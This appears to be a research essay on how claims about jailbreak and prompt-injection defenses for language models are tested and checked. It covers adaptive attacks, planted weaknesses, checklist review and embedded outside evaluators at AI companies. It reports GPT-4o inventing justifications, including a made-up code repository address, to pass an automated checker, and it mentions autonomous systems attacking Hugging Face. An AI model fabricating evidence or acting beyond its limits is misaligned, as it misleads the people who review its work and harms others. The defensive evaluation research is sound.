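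A long list of easy items doesn't make up for this. If a defense had to pass ten independent tests, each of which let through 90% of weak defenses, 314 weak ones would still pass all ten. The chance that a passing defense is robust would reach only 24%. The true figure would probably be lower, because real items are not independent and one weak attack can satisfy several at once.

Image research gives a rough estimate of the false-pass rate for an attack test. Two of the 13 flawed evaluations that Zimmermann and colleagues examined passed their attack tests. If 15% of weak defenses passed, the chance in this illustration would rise to 42%. But the 15% estimate comes from 13 hand-picked papers, and a flawed evaluation is not quite the same as a weak defense.

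For language models the false-pass rates are largely unknown, but some items are clearly easier for a weak defense to pass than others. A paper can report a clear threat model, an exact model version and a truthful count of attempts for any weak defense, so these disclosures alone are almost no evidence of robustness. They are worth requiring because they let other people run harder tests. An adapted attack by the authors should expose more weak defenses, although JBShield and Data Sentinel passed that test. An attack by a skilled outsider who wants to succeed probably has the lowest false-pass rate, which is a strong argument for the access requirement.

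Outside evaluators need access to more than the finished product. SecureBio, which assesses models for developers before release, follows a standard that it wrote with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum. It tests versions as close as possible to the one the public will get, and also asks for versions without safety filters. Comparing the two shows how much of the protection comes from the filters. In its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, calls third-party evaluators crucial to trusted adoption of AI.

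### An attack test for a language model

The simplest way to test an attack is to run it with the defense switched off. Narisetty and colleagues did this on a set of office tasks, such as summarizing a day's appointments, and the attack never succeeded, even without the defense, Progent. They checked that the planted instructions had reached the assistant and that it could carry out three of the six harmful goals when asked directly. The assistant had ignored the instructions. They concluded that those tasks couldn't show whether Progent worked and relied on the other two sets of tasks.

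Success against an undefended model doesn't show that an attack can break a defense, so researchers could also try it on a defense that others have already broken. According to *Revisiting JBShield*, Schwinn and Geisler reached 100% success against Circuit Breakers by changing three details of an attack that Circuit Breakers' own designers had used. An attack of that type that can't break Circuit Breakers probably isn't ready to test a new defense. But an attack that works on one defense may be badly suited to another, so Zimmermann and colleagues preferred to plant a weakness in the defense being tested.

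That is harder to do for language models, partly because there is no natural way to set the difficulty. In an image test, the planted weakness lies within a small range of allowed changes, and the gradient helps the attack find it. A weakness in a text model could be anywhere. If the tester trains the model to misbehave when it reads a certain trigger, any attack will find a common word, but none will find a random 20-character password, and that failure doesn't show whether the attack is weak.

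Making the change is also difficult. Zimmermann and colleagues retrained only the last layer of an image classifier, which gives one answer per picture. A language model writes its reply piece by piece, so retraining it to misbehave in one situation may change its behavior in others. Outsiders can't retrain a closed model at all. Finally, somebody has to judge whether the attack exploited the planted weakness or succeeded in some other way.

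The test would be easiest to build for defenses that enforce explicit rules. Suppose a defense forbids an assistant from sending money to anyone new. A tester could secretly add an exception for payments under five dollars, leave the rest of the defense the same, and see whether the adaptive attack gets the assistant to make such a payment. Software can check whether it did. As in the image test, the tester would also need to run fixed attacks as a control. If they trigger the exception about as often as the adaptive attack does, the exception was too easy to find.

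For a filter, the tester could replace dangerous content with a harmless stand-in that is easy to judge. The filter might block all dessert recipes except those containing citrus, and the attacker would try to get any dessert recipe. The tester could plant several such gaps, from broad to narrow, and report which ones the attack found. Human testers could take the same test. If they find most of the planted gaps within a day, a week without finding a real one is much better evidence that the filter is robust.

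Such a test would also produce false passes. A planted exception is a clearly defined gap in a rule, while real weaknesses often come from the model misreading a situation, and an attacker may be good at finding one kind but not the other. A team could also plant only the gaps it expects its attack to find. Having an outsider choose the gaps would help, but a standard public set would soon become another fixed benchmark that people could prepare for.

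### Lists that age

Any fixed list of requirements can lose its value over time, as a fixed set of attacks can. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 54.5% of those over five years old and 42.9% of those under two years old no longer separated the best models well. With so few benchmarks, the difference between the age groups could be due to chance, but the second figure shows that a test can lose its value within two years.

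Some requirements also depend on facts that may change. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues recommended human testers because people were often better attackers than software "at this moment in time". In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, an attacker run by a language model extracted every planted secret from three leading models that relied on their default safety settings, in two cases within ten rounds. If automated attackers become better than people, requiring human testers will add cost without adding much evidence.

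One response is to keep revising the list. Evertz and colleagues noted that earlier guides to mistakes in machine learning research predate modern language models, and they maintain an online appendix to their own guide. McCaslin and colleagues call STREAM "version 1" and expect to update it. Revision creates a smaller problem, since a paper that met the requirements in March may not meet them in September. Authors can address this by naming the version they followed, just as they should name the version of the model.

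A list will also last longer if its items describe comparisons instead of particular tools. An item like "run this attack for 500 steps" is out of date once someone invents a better attack, but "show that your adapted attack beats an unadapted one" and "show that the attack works with the defense off" still make sense when the attacks change. The sanity tests from 2019 are mostly comparisons, which is why several of them apply to language models with little change.

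### Claiming less

Another honest option for authors who can't meet a requirement is to claim less, with a qualification for each missing piece of evidence. A team that used only a public collection of attacks can say that its defense blocks known attacks. If it allowed one attempt per case, it can say so in the same sentence as the success rate, and if it tested one model, it can name that model. *RAISED* limited its claim in much this way.

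A narrow claim can still be useful. An accurate claim about PIGuard would include the share of AgentDojo cases in which it withstood attack in the re-test, the model used, the number of attempts the attacker had, and how many fewer tasks were completed with the defense in place. A company could base a decision on that claim, and nobody would mistake it for a promise of safety.

Rando and colleagues recommend that research meant to advance scientific understanding focus on small, precisely defined problems, such as defending against changes to an image that stay within a limit of 8/255. Keeping one particular password secret is another such problem, because anyone can check whether the password got out. They admit that a decade of work has not solved even the image problem, and argue that researchers who can't make progress on precise problems have little hope with vague ones. They still accept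 that showing a real system can be made to cause harm is valuable, even when "harm" is hard to define.

Narrow claims have two drawbacks. Readers tend to forget qualifications, especially when authors put them in a limitations section and leave "robust" in the title, so the qualification has to appear wherever the claim does. Authors can also narrow a claim until it is true but useless, for example by saying that a defense stops the 100 attacks they trained it on. To be worth publishing, a claim should describe an attacker that users of the defense might face. For most products, that attacker can read the paper and try more than once, so a team that wants to say anything about real use will probably need an adaptive test with repeated attempts.

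## Who would check the answers, and at what cost?

A team can meet all eight requirements on paper without seriously testing its defense, so their value depends on who checks the answers. The table lists the possible checkers, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Checker | Can detect | Will often miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authors | Forgotten steps and bugs | Attacks they didn't think of or didn't want to find | Their own time |
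| Peer reviewers | Missing details and failed sanity tests | Wrong numbers and poorly adapted attacks | An hour or more of expert time per paper |
| An AI assistant that reads the paper | Gaps between the form and the paper | Details that authors invent | Little money, but some time lost to false alarms |
| A committee that runs the code | Missing code and results that don't match it | A weak attack that runs correctly | Volunteers' time and computing power |
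| Independent testers who attack the defense | Weaknesses they can exploit | Weaknesses nobody thought to try | Skilled work and access to the defense |

### Authors and reviewers

Authors can check their answers with the least effort because they have the code running and know the design. A team that switches off its defense and reruns the attack may learn the same day that the attack never worked. But self-checking does little if the team doesn't want to find problems, and authors' answers can be unreliable even on simple points. At NeurIPS in 2019, reviewers did not confirm more than a quarter of authors' statements that they had supplied code.

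Peer reviewers can catch any fault that shows in the paper, such as an adapted attack that did worse than the original, but checking takes time. The statistician who compared papers with reporting guidelines at *Medicina Clínica* needed a little over an hour for each. *Use of an LLM as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues) reports that NeurIPS received 17,491 submissions in 2024. At an hour each, checking them all would take one person nearly ten years of full-time work. If one submission in 50 proposed a defense, checking only those would take about 350 hours, which a conference could divide among a few dozen people.

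### An AI assistant for the form

In 2024, NeurIPS tested a cheaper way to check answers. Before the submission deadline, authors could send their paper and completed checklist to an assistant built on GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's leading models. For each of the 15 questions, the assistant compared the author's answer and justification with the paper, wrote comments, and marked the item as fine or in need of improvement. Only the authors saw the results.

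The assistant tested in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) received 234 submissions. The study usually calls these 234 papers, but some authors submitted the same paper more than once, so there were 184 distinct papers. Those 184 were about 1% of the papers submitted to the conference, and all came from volunteers.

Of the 63 authors who answered surveys before and after using the assistant, 70% found it useful and 70% said they would revise their paper or checklist. In the later summary, which covers 65 authors, 59 had expected the assistant to be useful, but only 46 found that it was. Goldberg and colleagues found no sign that authors who answered the second survey had started out more enthusiastic than those who didn't, but authors who had a bad experience may still have been less likely to reply.

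Authors mostly described changes to the form. Fourteen said they would write fuller justifications for their checklist answers, six said they would add details about experiments, data or computing, and two said they would correct a wrong answer. In the 40 cases where authors submitted a paper twice, they changed at least one justification in 39 and at least one answer in 22. More than half of the rewritten justifications at least doubled in length. Goldberg and colleagues compared the two versions of each form, not of each paper, so they can't say how much the papers improved. The experiment also had no comparison group.

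The assistant made many mistakes. Of the 52 survey responses that described problems, 20 called it inaccurate and 14 called it too strict. It often asked for information that was already in the paper. It mistook one author's thought experiment for a real experiment and asked for details of the setup. It treated another paper as involving human subjects because the paper discussed "interpretability".

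The assistant's marks would also have done little to help a reviewer pick out the papers that deserve a closer look. It rated every submission as needing improvement on at least 8 of the 15 items, and more than half as needing it on 12 or 13. When authors resubmitted a paper without changing their response to a question, the assistant still changed its mark 19% of the time, although some of those changes may reflect edits to the paper itself.

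### Invented justifications

Goldberg and colleagues also tested what would happen if a conference used the assistant to enforce the checklist. They gave another model, GPT-4o, the authors' checklist responses and told it to rewrite the justifications without changing the papers. GPT-4o had three rounds to revise them using the assistant's comments, then kept the highest-scoring justification for each question.

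Average marks rose on 14 of the 15 questions, but some of the new justifications were false. GPT-4o described computing hardware that did not appear in the paper and made up a web address for a code repository. The assistant, which did not open links, accepted both. NeurIPS (2024) concluded that such a tool could help authors but "may be a poor substitute for human review".

Models have improved a lot since GPT-4, so the error rates are out of date. Newer tools can also check more than a paper's text. At STAI-X, for example, AI agents examined authors' code. An agent that opened the link would have found that the repository didn't exist. But newer models can also invent more plausible details, and no assistant that sees only the paper can tell whether the authors ran the experiment they describe. If a conference gave authors unlimited tries at its automated checker, they could keep changing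 their answers until they passed, much as attackers with unlimited tries can keep changing their attacks until one gets past a defense.

### Committees that run the code

Some security conferences, including USENIX Security, have volunteer committees that test the code behind accepted papers. This process is called artifact evaluation. A committee can award separate badges for code that is publicly available, code that works, and results that the committee reproduced. Because the evaluation usually follows acceptance, authors whose code fails typically don't get the badge but still publish the paper.

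Running other people's code takes time and often fails, as *AutoAdvExBench* found with older image defenses. Even at STAI-X, where the papers were new and their authors could answer questions, the checkers could not fully reproduce about half of the tables and figures.

A committee also has no reason to doubt a weak attack that runs as described. If the committee reruns the attack and gets the reported 0% success rate, the paper earns its badge.

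NeurIPS added a track in 2026 that comes closer to testing whether claims are true. The *Call for Reproducibility Papers* invites studies of work published at leading machine learning venues since 2025, including failures to reproduce a result. Studies can also test whether a claim holds beyond the original experiments, so one could try a new attack on an old defense. The journal *TMLR* reviews each study first, and the authors then present it at NeurIPS alongside the ordinary papers. This gives researchers some career credit for work that journals and conferences often undervalue.

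The track is a limited way to enforce a checklist. Researchers choose which papers to re-examine, so most claims will probably never be checked. The studies also come after publication, when other teams may already have relied on the claim. NeurIPS strongly recommends that the re-testers share their own code but doesn't require it.

### Testers who want the attack to work

An independent tester who breaks a defense provides stronger evidence than any other checker, because anyone with access can repeat the attack, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence.

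Such testing need not be expensive. The prizes in Nasr and colleagues' contest came to $500 per challenge, not counting the cost of running the models or the organizers' work. Automated attacks cost less to repeat. Suppose a test has 100 cases and each attempt costs ten cents to run. One attempt per case would cost $10, 50 per case would cost $500, and the 800 per case that Nasr and colleagues allowed would cost $8,000. The model that writes the attacks would add to these totals.

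A shorter search would often be enough. At least half of the cases that Nasr's automated search broke against PIGuard on Gemini 2.5 Pro took 46 tries or fewer. Stopping at 50 tries would have shown an attack success rate of at least 35%, compared with 0% for the fixed attack. Weak defenses tend to fail early, so testers need the full search mainly for defenses that may be strong.

AI therefore seems better suited to attacking defenses than to grading completed checklists. A false justification can fool an AI grader, while a person or a program can often confirm that an AI's attack worked. Automated attackers failed against most of the real defenses in *AutoAdvExBench* and broke fewer scenarios than people did in Nasr's contest, but those results predate today's models. A conference could reasonably reject an overstated claim because an automated attack succeeded, but it shouldn't certify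 a defense because the attack failed.

### Outside checks on company claims

AI companies make safety claims in documents that no conference reviews. Anthropic, for example, publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Such claims are broader than an attack success rate, but readers have the same trouble checking them, because the company chooses the tests and reports the results.

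METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of these reports. METR (2026) examined a section of the February 2026 report arguing that the risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research and development was very low. Part of the evidence came from an internal survey about use of the model. METR judged the sample too small and the answer options too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

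An August report went through a similar check. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, considered the risk that models would pursue goals their developers did not intend. The three METR researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. The researchers' best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic said, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so someone who read only the public version would probably have been too confident in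 the monitoring.

### More access, with conditions

Jurkovic and colleagues had begun their review under older terms. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

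For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data about how much AI was speeding up its research. It then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR about what it shows.

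METR used its access to partly disagree with the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed one of the company's early warning thresholds.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organizations whose staff would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which makes it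 more like a contractor than an outside check.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out their terms publicly. The table compares these terms with METR's at Anthropic.

| Assessor | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with access similar to an employee's | No veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions |
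| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavorable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | OpenAI may ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on models that only OpenAI uses |

Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the results will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, not to the public. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

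The OpenAI program falls short of the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Transluce says its own access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objected that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two groups seem able to talk to its employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

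Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for wide access on practical grounds, pointing out that outsiders have often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Such a test could not have caught the recent incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked the AI company Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in the matter because it does external testing itself. The argument also applies to defenses, since a filter on the public product doesn't protect anyone from a model that runs inside the company without it.

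Assessment on this scale costs far more than peer review. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for it, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic also acknowledged that there is no settled way to pay for independent evaluation. An assessor who depends on a company's money may hesitate to criticize that company. This is presumably why Transluce is accepting only computing, equipment and office space from OpenAI for its pilot, though few nonprofits can afford to work that way for long.

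### Objections to enforcement

Reviewers are already short of time, and strict checking would give them more to do. A conference can reduce the load by checking only papers that claim robustness and by having authors supply evidence that is quick to read. For example, if a paper has to report in a fixed place how often an attack succeeded with the defense off, a reviewer can check that number in a few minutes.

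Enforcement could also favor rich laboratories. A university group may not be able to afford thousands of attempts on a leading commercial model, and requiring them would shut the group out or push it toward weaker models. The figures for PIGuard suggest a modest budget can still expose a weak defense. A conference could therefore set a low minimum, ask authors to state how much they spent, and leave larger tests to whoever wants to rely on the defense. Companies could help by giving researchers free computing time, but this would give them some influence over who tests their products.

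A company with a closed system may be unable to release its model or filter without helping attackers or competitors. Under the guidance for the 2024 NeurIPS checklist, access to a hosted model counted as one way to make a result reproducible, so a company can let outsiders send attacks to a system without giving them a copy. The company would still have to keep the tested version running, permit the attacks, and not quietly block the testers' accounts. If it refuses, readers can treat its figure as an untested claim.

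Checking also takes time, and AI models change quickly. METR published its review of Anthropic's February report in May, and its reviews of the August report in October and November. A defense paper held back for three months might describe a model that few people still use. Authors could instead publish at once with a claim limited to their own tests, and strengthen the claim after outsiders have attacked the defense.

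Some readers will also take a completed form as proof of safety. A conference badge could make this worse, because a badge for working code looks much like a badge for a working defense. Removing the form wouldn't solve the problem, since readers already trust bare percentages. A better answer is to make any label describe the test, for example "outside testers had the code for 40 hours and did not break it".

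Much of the cost depends on how strong a claim the authors want to make. A conference could set requirements in tiers, with each stronger claim needing a stronger checker:

| What the abstract may claim | What someone must check first |
|---|---|
| The defense blocks a named set of attacks | A reviewer confirms that the paper identifies the attacks and shows that they work with the defense off |
| The defense withstood an adaptive attack of a stated size | A committee runs the defense, and a reviewer reads the attack test and the log of failed attempts |
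| The defense is robust to attackers who know how it works | Independent testers attack it with full details and a reward for success |

Under this scheme, a small group could publish a new idea without expensive tests, which would be required only for the few papers that make the broadest claims. JBShield could have reached the second tier with its 0% result, but it would have needed an outsider's attack to reach the third. Reviewers would have to apply the limits to titles and press releases as well as abstracts, or authors would move the word "robust" to whichever of these went unchecked. A conference has no control over a company's press office, so for commercial products a regulator or a large customer would have to insist on the outside test.
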